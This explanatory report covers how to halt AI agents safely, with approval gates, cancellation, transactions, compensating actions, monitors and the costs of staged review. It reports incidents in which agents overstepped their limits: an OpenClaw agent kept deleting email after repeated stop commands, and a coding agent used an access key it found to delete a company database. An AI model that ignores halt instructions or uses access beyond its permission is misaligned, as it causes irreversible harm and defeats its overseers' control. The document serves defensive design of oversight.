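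A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they do a different check and don't know the first reviewer's verdict. Before a large payment, one person could confirm that the company needs the parts while another copies the account number from the supplier's original invoice, without seeing the number the agent entered. Software can then hold the payment unless the two numbers match. Anthropic found that people who know the subject of a task recover from an agent's errors more easily, whether or not they are good programmers, so the person who confirms the need for the parts should probably be someone who works on the factory floor.

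## Making a halt take effect and leaving a safe state

After a reviewer or monitor decides to halt a run, something still has to prevent the agent's next action. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, repeatedly told an agent to stop, but it kept deleting her email.

The agent was OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat message. Yue had told it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the condensing of older messages in a long session. In Yue's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes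 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

Willison also describes Yue's screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the run by killing all the processes on the machine.

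Yue's checkpoint was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so it could disappear when the software condensed them. Yue wasn't sure this was the whole explanation, because she thought she might have missed an instruction to be proactive when removing the others. Neither problem would have mattered if the agent had lacked permission to delete email. Afterwards the agent told her it had saved the approval rule in its memory. That may make the rule harder to lose, but the rule still works only if the agent follows it.

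The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more weeks of testing on it would not have revealed the fault, though a trial on a copy of the full inbox might have.

Yue's messages went to the agent that was deleting her email, so they could work only if the agent acted on them. Killing the processes worked because the operating system can end them without the agent's cooperation. Anyone starting a long run should find out beforehand how to stop it from wherever they will be, for example by using a phone to cut off the agent's access to the email account. Trying the stop once on a harmless run is also worthwhile.

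### An approval that pauses only one action

Developers usually build agents on a framework, ready-made software that calls the model, runs its tools and provides controls such as approvals, cancellation and time limits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names suggest in six widely used frameworks. Most of the tests used short scripted workflows with no AI model, so any failure in those tests came from the framework.

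Five of the six agent frameworks can hold an action for approval: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all five, Khan found that another action could go through while the run was supposed to be waiting. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

Suppose an agent that orders factory parts proposes two actions in the same step. One is to pay the supplier, which needs approval, and the other is to email the factory that the parts are on their way. The framework starts both together to save time, then pauses the payment but still sends the email. If the reviewer rejects the payment, the factory will be expecting parts that nobody has bought. A faster review wouldn't prevent this, because the framework finishes sending the email before it can receive the reviewer's decision.

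Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and up to three actions with outside effects. All 577 actions in the same round of work as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the gate on its own path. Developers can keep consequential actions from taking effect during the pause by never running them alongside an approval, though the agent will work more slowly.

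This problem matters more the more often a model proposes such actions together. Khan ran four models 300 times each on three tasks chosen because they tend to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. The count ranged from 0 of 300 runs for a DeepSeek model to 133 for GPT-4o. Whenever a model proposed the actions together, the framework executed one of them during the pause.

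The problem was rare on ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a change also included a lookup, although GPT-4o put two changes in one batch nine times. But some jobs call for two changes at once, such as releasing software and telling the team about it. On five such jobs, GPT-4o proposed both changes together in all 500 runs.

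These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding about another. Users might not notice when this happens, so the reports don't show how common it is. The tests are strong evidence that the gap exists, but only weak evidence of how often it causes harm.

### Actions that arrive late or happen twice

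Cancelling a run can make the framework stop waiting for a tool while the tool keeps running. For example, a tool might send an email just after the user sees that the run has ended. Khan reproduced this problem in all six frameworks, though not with every kind of tool.

Time limits can fail in the same way. In three frameworks, the action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished. OpenAI's kit rejected its built-in time limit for a tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem before anything runs.

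Resuming after an approval can repeat an action. Both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from its beginning. If that step charged a customer's card and then asked for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment would charge the card again. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, but a developer could miss it. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

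Companies also use a system called Temporal to run long jobs that have to survive crashes. It avoided the double charge in Khan's tests, but it still let a parallel action through during a wait for approval, and its documentation contains no guarantee that it would block one. A system that recovers better from crashes therefore won't necessarily pause actions more reliably.

Anyone who sees "cancelled" or "timed out" should check whether the action happened before trying it again.

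### A gate that every action must pass

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate, which runs outside the framework. Each tool has to ask it for permission and acts only if the answer is yes. The program follows four rules:

- Hold any action that needs approval until someone decides.
- Once someone has rejected an action, keep refusing it.
- Release the same action only once.
- After someone cancels a run, refuse all its later actions.

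The framework can still start actions in the wrong order, but they can't take effect without permission. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during a pause.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes and typically took 1.1 milliseconds per change. At that rate, updating 10,000 customer records would take about 11 seconds longer. A more robust mode saves each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it. This takes roughly 10 milliseconds per change, or under two minutes for 10,000 records. Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer than either.

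If the gate fails, the tools have to treat the lack of a response as a rejection. This is the right choice for payments, but a broken gate then stops the work. An approver who never answers would also leave an action waiting indefinitely, so Khan added an optional timer that rejects the action after a set period.

The gate can stop only tools that are connected to it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect can act freely. In Khan's stricter versions, the operating system blocks tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly instead. Even then, approving a command allows everything that command does, as with the script that deleted 48,000 files in September.

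The evidence comes from the gate's developer, and 20 episodes are too few to show how it would perform in heavy everyday use. But the principle doesn't depend on those results. If a gate outside OpenClaw had controlled Yue's email account, it would have held every deletion whether or not the agent retained her instruction.

### Warnings that only advise

A monitor's warning doesn't stop a bad run if the software only records it and continues. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of bad runs, but the software acts on only half of the warnings. It then stops 40% of bad runs. Raising detection to 90% would increase that to 45%, while acting on every warning would increase it to 80%.

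Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, tested agents that check their own plans for dangerous steps. The harmful step went ahead in 48.3% of runs when the software only logged the warnings, compared with 10.8% when any warning ended the run. The stricter rule also halted about 2% of harmless tasks. Most of the harmful steps that still went ahead did so because the check missed the danger or produced a result too vague for the software to act on.

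A company therefore has to decide what happens when a check gives no clear answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, propose a rule for agents that design machine parts. A confirmed violation blocks a proposed change, and a missing fact puts it on hold. The change goes ahead only when there is no violation and nothing important is unknown.

Their example is a metal plate that cools a battery. The agent has to widen the plate's channels from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. A simulation could then run without errors on the old shape and produce a report that appears to approve the new one. To catch this, a check has to measure the channels in the saved file, because a successful save doesn't show that their width changed.

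In the prototype's tests, none of 29 hazardous changes went through. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the software follows its own rules on a fixed set of cases, not as an estimate of how safe it would be in a factory.

Blocking on every doubt suits actions that nobody can undo, while advice is often enough for the rest.

### Halfway through a transfer

An immediate halt can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving $500 from a company's savings account to its current account. It first subtracts the money from one and then adds it to the other.

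| When the run halts | Savings | Current account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | $2,000 | $300 | $2,300 |
| After the subtraction | $1,500 | $300 | $1,800 |
| After both actions | $1,500 | $800 | $2,300 |
| After the subtraction, followed by a full restart | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |

If an agent transfers $500 by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another, a halt between the two actions leaves $500 missing. Restarting from the beginning subtracts the money twice but adds it only once, so $500 is still missing at the end. Reversing the order doesn't help, because a halt would then leave an extra $500.

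#### All or nothing

If both accounts are in one database, the agent can put the two changes in a *transaction*, a group that the database applies either completely or not at all. If the run halts before the database makes the changes final, it discards both and the savings account still holds $2,000.

Transactions are the best solution where available, but they rarely extend beyond one system. An agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another can't make the two bookings final at the same instant. A transaction can also block other users from the records it is changing, so it should not stay open during a long wait for a reviewer.

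#### Compensating actions

When a single transaction isn't possible, the agent can reverse a completed step with a new one, called a compensating action. For the transfer, this means paying the $500 back into savings. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described organising long jobs this way and called such jobs sagas. Each step in a saga has its own compensating action. If the job stops after step three, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

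A compensation doesn't erase what happened in between. If the savings account was $500 short for a day and a tax payment failed, returning the money doesn't cancel the penalty. Cancelling a hotel room may incur a fee, and the recipient of a confidential email still knows what it said after an apology.

This is another reason to put reversible steps before an irreversible one. Any steps after the irreversible one should be safe to retry until they succeed. For a parts order, the agent could reserve the parts, pay, and then update the company's records. If the run halts before the payment, the agent cancels the reservation. If it halts afterwards, the agent finishes updating the records.

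#### Safe repetition

After a halt, it may be unclear whether the last action succeeded. For example, an agent might ask a bank to add $500 to an account, and the run might end after the bank adds the money but before its reply arrives. Without that reply, repeating the request might add the money twice, but not repeating it might leave the money missing if the first request failed.

One solution is to give each payment its own reference, called an idempotency key, and have the bank refuse a second payment with the same key. Khan points out that the key has to stay the same on every attempt, as it does when it is based on the order number. If each attempt gets a new random key, the bank treats the repeat as a different payment. If two separate orders share a key by mistake, the bank wrongly refuses the second, which is less dangerous because someone can see the error.

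Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting a customer's address to the same street twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding $500 to a balance twice adds $1,000.

### End each stage where it is safe to stay

A pause at a checkpoint might last a minute or a weekend, and if the reviewer halts the run, the agent may never carry out the next action. Every checkpoint therefore has to come at a point where the company could leave things as they are. That is true before and after the transfer, but not between the two actions.

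This changes where the checkpoints go. Suppose an agent has to make 100 transfers of two actions each, and the spacing rule for multi-step plans gives a check every 11 actions. The first check would fall halfway through the sixth transfer. Checking every 10 or 12 actions avoids splitting a transfer and adds almost no time, because the total time barely changes near the best interval.

Some states are safe only for a while. Many card payments have two parts, an authorisation that reserves the customer's money and a capture that collects it. Khan notes that if a reviewer approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the reservation remains, and someone has to cancel it or wait for it to expire. A plan that pauses between the two needs to cancel the reservation if nobody decides within a set time.

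A serious fault can also come to light in the middle of a group. Usually, the system should start no new groups and either finish or reverse the current one. If continuing would itself cause harm, the run should stop at once. Yue was right to kill the processes immediately, because each deletion was independent of the others and every further one made things worse. Killing a program halfway through a transfer, however, would leave $500 missing. A company could give its reviewers both kinds of stop and decide in advance which one suits each task.

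The agent's software should also write a short note before and after each action, such as "sending email 412" and "sent email 412". If a halted run's record ends with "sending email 412", only that email is in doubt, and someone can check the mail server to see whether it was sent. Without a record, an agent that has emailed half of a customer list has to guess where to resume.

The situation may also have changed while the agent was stopped. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent resumes from a saved copy of a design that someone has since replaced. Before continuing, the agent should recheck anything its next action relies on.

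### Delayed deletion and working copies

Soft deletion hides an item immediately but permanently removes it only after a delay. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the deletion without asking for confirmation.

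Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, so that customers could change their minds. But the agent had found an access key on disk and sent the command directly to Railway's systems, where deletion was immediate, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. Railway recovered the data, and the customer was back in business within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made either way.

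The delay also has to last longer than people take to notice the loss. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay has expired. A delay can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a time. For example, if an agent's emails wait in an outbox for half an hour, a halt during that time can still stop them from being sent.

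Another way to make stopping safe is to have the agent work on a copy. When converting the 10,000 customer records, it could write the results to a new table and leave the old one in use. Someone checks the new table, and the company then switches over in a single step. A halt before the switch affects no customers, and the old table remains available if a fault appears afterwards. But the company has to carry over any changes customers make in the meantime.

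The copy must be separate from the original, which it wasn't in the September deletion. It must also be disconnected from the outside world, or the trial may email real customers. It should be about as large as the original if compaction or a full disk could cause trouble.

### When the undo fails

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 found that human error caused the loss of the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a few weeks before its premiere, and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that an AI agent deleted the edit. The newspaper put the loss at hundreds of days of work, as cited in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026).

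The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027. An agent that deletes files relies on the same kind of backup. A company doesn't know that a backup works until someone has restored a file from it and opened that file.

Backups can also be lost along with the data. Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume removed both. Backups should be stored where the agent's access keys can't reach them. A system that automatically saves good copies can still overwrite the last good copy with a bad one, as Azure's did in October 2025.

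Separate copies have limited the damage in other cases. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were later recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service.

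An attempt to undo a mistake is a new action that can also go wrong. An agent running Claude Opus 5 made an error during a routine backup and, while trying to clean up, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. After a fault, an agent should therefore stop and wait for approval before it deletes or restores anything, unless someone has already tested that exact procedure.

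### Guidance for agents and a legal duty to provide a stop

An agent can also leave a job half-finished by deciding to stop. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway. The reason given is that a half-finished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The constitution also says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

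This fits the case of the transfer, but an agent often can't know about a problem before it starts. On the fortieth of 100 transfers, it might discover that the list contains duplicates. If it finishes or reverses that transfer and then stops, it avoids leaving a transfer half-finished or making the remaining duplicate ones. The passage doesn't permit Claude to continue when someone tells it to stop, since under the constitution, Claude also shouldn't undermine people's ability to halt it. But like Yue's instruction, the constitution relies on the model to follow it, so it can't replace a stop that works from outside the model.

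The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and an agent that tidies an inbox would not normally count as high-risk.

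The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an EU amendment in force since July postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, so what counts as one will depend on the task. If a bank halts an agent that handles loan applications, leaving an application undecided for a day may be safe, but leaving an approved loan half paid out is not.

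## When the safety gained is worth the time lost

Pausing an agent costs money even when nothing is wrong, so a company has to decide which jobs deserve it. Running a job in stages is worthwhile when

p × A > C + D + F

- p is the chance that the job contains a fault.
- A is the harm that stages avoid if it does, meaning the damage from one uninterrupted run minus the damage from a run in stages.
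- C is the price of the checks, mostly reviewers' time.
- D is the cost of finishing later.
- F is the average cost of false alarms, meaning the chance that a healthy run halts times the cost of investigating and restarting it.

### Pricing the 10,000 records

Suppose the script that converts the customer records would garble 20% of them, and each garbled record costs $5 to repair. One uninterrupted run would damage 2,000 records and cost $10,000. With checks after 10, 110 and 1,110 records, the average damage is about four records, or $20, so the saving, A, is about $9,980. Three ten-minute checks by someone paid $60 an hour cost $30. If delay and false alarms cost nothing, running in stages saves money on average once p, the probability of this fault, exceeds 30/9,980, or about 0.3%.

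Few companies could show that their agent's scripts cause faults in less than 0.3% of jobs, the break-even rate. By the rule of three, they would need about 1,000 similar jobs in a row without a fault. After 100 clean jobs, a fault rate of 3% is still plausible, ten times the break-even rate.

A reviewer can't read 1,000 records in ten minutes, but a sample is enough to catch a fault this common. If the reviewer reads the first ten records and 20 from each of the next two stages, the average damage rises only from 4.1 records to 4.4.

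Most of the benefit comes from the check after ten records. That check alone costs $10 and cuts the expected damage from $10,000 to about $1,080, so it pays if the chance of the fault is above 0.11%. Adding the check after 110 records removes nearly all the remaining damage and pays if the chance is above about 0.9%. The check after 1,110 records adds almost nothing against this fault, because someone will almost certainly have noticed it by then. The last check saves about $147 against a fault that damages 1% of records, so it pays if the chance of such a fault is above roughly 7%.

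The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 20% fault.

| Assumption | Harm avoided if there is a fault | Cost of staging | Chance of a fault at which staging pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $9,980 | $30 | 0.3% |
| Waiting for the checks costs $300 | $9,980 | $330 | 3.3% |
| Waiting for the checks costs $3,000 | $9,980 | $3,030 | 30% |
| Every healthy run halts once, at $60 each | $9,980 | $90 | 0.9% |
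| The reviewer recognises one damaged record in ten | $9,800 | $30 | 0.3% |
| The reviewer can't recognise this damage at all | $0 | $30 | never |
| An hour's work restores every record | at most $60 | $30 | at least 50% |
| Each damaged record costs $500 | about $998,000 | $30 | 0.003% |

Whether stages are worthwhile depends most on whether the damage can be undone. If the company keeps the old table and can restore it in an hour, stages are worthwhile only when the script has at least a 50% chance of being faulty. If each damaged record costs $500 because a stranger has seen it, they are worthwhile even if only one job in 33,000 has the fault. Delay is the next most important factor, and it can rule out stages altogether if waiting does more harm than they would prevent.

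### One chance to notice

The reviewer's quality makes little difference for the customer records, because the fault damages so many of them that even a careless person soon comes across one. It matters more for a single payment, where the reviewer has only one chance to catch the error.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this case. Reviewing an item is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is greater than r + c/L, where r is the chance that it is still wrong after the review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If the reviewer catches a share d of errors and adds none, the rule becomes

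chance of an error > c/(dL)

Suppose a two-minute check costs $2 and a payment to the wrong account loses $1,000. A reviewer who catches every error is worth paying if more than 0.2% of payments are wrong. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, is worth paying only if more than 1.5% are wrong.

The amount of review a company needs also depends on the agent, but the agent's accuracy is a poor guide to that amount. Wang and colleagues' study of long agent runs cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed less review may have been better at identifying its doubtful answers, which would let people skip more of the rest.

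Errors can also spread when nobody looks at the actions they pass through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with the average cost per action

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The cost is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at the nearest possible share if that falls outside 0 to 100%. If β is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the company should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of the cost of a review, that share falls to about 8%. The model treats all actions as equally dangerous and all reviews as perfect. A company that knows which actions are irreversible can do better by reviewing those and leaving most others alone.

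An AI reviewer can make this kind of trade-off if it is told how much time each check takes and how much each missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes 540 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by AI. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check would break even at an error rate of 4.5%. The model mostly checked nothing when errors were rarer than that and everything when they were more common. At 5%, where the two choices would take nearly the same time on average, it checked every line 54% of the time. It almost never checked only some of the lines, although partial checks would have been useful. The model also had the error rate, which a company usually has to guess.

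### How much time checks take

In the survey of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of 20 case studies needed answers in real time. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork can wait a few seconds for an automatic check, but one talking to a customer by phone can't. Waiting over a weekend for a human reviewer may be too long even for a system that can take five minutes to answer.

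*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured the delay from checking every action with an AI monitor. The agent took 3.75 seconds per step, and the monitor added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. A simpler monitor added 0.15 seconds but returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe. The slower one also gave a reason and, when it referred a decision to a person, a question for them to answer. On a 200-step job lasting 12.5 minutes, the slower monitor would add about five minutes and the faster one 30 seconds. The slower one could still save time overall if people can read its explanations instead of the whole record.

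### When waiting does harm

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

The fixes went out in stages. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a months-long effort to get them to the biggest web hosts before the public release on 21 October. The rollout started with the companies that run the most servers, unlike a canary release, because the main danger was that attackers would reach those servers before the fixes did.

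Because the fixes were released in stages, the secret had more time and more places to leak. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that leaked details turned a routine fix into an emergency and led some organisations to shut down their websites as a precaution. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attacks came on 17 October, four days before the public release, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

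Even so, Whittaker concluded on 30 October that the secrecy had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. A secret that leaks after several months can still give the biggest hosts time to prepare. Whittaker also credited luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

#### When hurrying does harm

In November, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". If Clayton is right, patching and restarting a few similar machines first would probably have revealed the problem.

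A slower release doesn't guarantee safety. Microsoft traced part of its November outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the month's outages were linked, so we can't conclude from them that hurried patching was a common cause.

Most newly discovered software flaws don't lead to known attacks. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites a count of 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about one in 73. A company that installs every patch without testing it therefore takes a risk that is usually unnecessary. But the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and some flaws may have gone unused because people patched them quickly.

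A company can weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of delaying a good one by comparing their expected costs. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of disabling every server it reaches, at a cost of $1,000 each, and attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched servers a day, at a cost of $50,000 each. For each server that waits for the result of a canary, the company avoids $20 of expected damage from a bad patch but adds $50 a day of expected damage from attackers. The canary is therefore worthwhile if it reveals a bad patch within 0.4 days, or about 9.6 hours. If attacks become ten times as frequent, the limit falls to just under an hour, so a short canary can still be worthwhile in an emergency, though a week of testing would not be.

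Agents face the same choice when they block attacks or stop fraudulent payments. When Azure slowed its releases after the October 2025 outage, its customers' urgent changes also had to wait.

Sometimes an agent can take a reversible action at once and leave the permanent one until after a check. A bank's agent could freeze a card that someone may have stolen, then wait for a person's approval before cancelling it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement for tuning a computer. A fast AI model adjusted a setting every second, and a slower model replaced that setting with its own after 10 to 15 seconds. In a 20-second test, the computer's slowest responses took about 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 with the slow one alone. Acting before the check works only if the temporary action does little harm when it is wrong, and even a frozen card is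 a serious problem for a customer stranded abroad.

### Ways to lose less time

#### Preparing the next stage during the check

While a reviewer reads the first batch of emails, the agent can draft the next batch without sending it. If the reviewer approves, the drafts are ready. If not, the agent throws them away.

Ye and colleagues tested the general idea on chess between two AI players. While one player thought, a faster model guessed its move and the other player began preparing replies. With three guesses per turn, at least one was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. In their mathematical model, each correct guess lets one step overlap with the next. If a share g of turns has a correct guess and guessing takes no time, the saving is g/(1 + g), which is 35% for the chess games and 50% if there is a correct guess every turn. The real saving was smaller, partly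 because guessing takes time.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, so a reviewer's decision is much easier to guess than a chess move. If an agent prepares the next stage while waiting for approval, most of that work would therefore be useful. The company gives up little protection as long as the preparation changes nothing outside the agent's workspace. But a reviewer may be more reluctant to say no if the next stage is already finished.

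#### Working ahead on a copy

The agent can also carry out the next stage on a copy and keep the result only if the check passes. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this method for programming agents, together with guesses about what tools would return. The combination cut the average time per job by 11.8% to 32.5%, with the largest savings when the agent's model was fastest. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so savings in live use may differ.

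Guessing several steps ahead rarely works. In tests by Chen and colleagues, guesses exactly matched the agent's next action 20.9% of the time, but its next five actions only 1.2% of the time. Their software instead guesses one slow action that the agent is likely to need later and runs it early on a copy of the files. Guessing only the slow actions is enough because 17% of tool calls accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools. The software uses the result only if the agent then requests exactly that action and the original files haven't changed since the copy was made.

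While someone checks the first ten customer records, the agent could convert the rest into a separate table. A rejection would waste only computing time. But small stages would no longer protect the company against faults that spread beyond the copy, such as a script that fills a shared disk. A copy also can't contain the effects of a sent email or a payment, so Chen and colleagues exclude actions whose effects they can't isolate.

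#### Working on something else

An agent waiting for approval on one job can start another. This keeps the agent busy, but it doesn't finish the first job any sooner, and it sends more requests to the same reviewers, who may already have too many.

Running parts of a job side by side finishes it sooner. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) estimates that an agent that scores research papers five at a time could be up to 4.3 times as fast. The estimate leaves out queues and limits on how often the agent can call its model, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Running parts side by side also reduces protection if they have effects. When an agent starts five stages together, all five are exposed to a fault before the first result arrives, as happened to the volunteers in the TGN1412 trial.

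Running a monitor while the agent keeps working has the same weakness. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns that a harmful action may take effect before a slower monitor can intervene. The September cleanup deleted about 540 files a second, so it would have deleted about 850 before a monitor that took 1.57 seconds reached a verdict. If that verdict had been right and had stopped the script, the total would still have been far below 55,550.

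#### Widening the stages after a good record

A company that has run the same conversion many times without trouble can use fewer checks. By the figures above, it should drop the check after 1,110 records first and keep the check after ten, which takes the least time for the harm it prevents. With fewer checks, the company loses early warning of anything that has changed since the last good run, such as the model or the script.

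### Choosing a mode

Batch execution suits jobs that are small, easy to undo, or unsafe to leave half-finished, such as a transfer between two accounts. It can also suit emergencies when even a short check would take too long. An agent that renames a dozen files under version control doesn't need supervision. But people choose batch execution because they believe the job is small and reversible, and they can be wrong, as in the September cleanup.

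Stages with automatic checks suit large numbers of similar actions whose results software can measure, such as converting records or updating servers. They add seconds rather than hours, so they are worth using even when the chance of a fault is small. But the checks catch only the problems their designers thought to measure. In October 2025, for example, Azure's bad settings passed every check. People may also stop looking for problems once the checks have passed.

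Stages with human approval suit the few actions that can't be undone and could do a lot of damage, or that depend on something only a person knows, such as what the user meant. But human approval can also give false reassurance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) criticises the usual assumption that reviewers are perfect and always available. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. If a company can't give reviewers the time and information to find such faults, their approval adds delay but little safety.

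A single job can use all three modes. The agent could convert all the customer records into a new table in one run, software could compare every phone number with the original, and a person could approve the switch to the new table. The job would then wait for a person only once, just before the conversion affects any customers.
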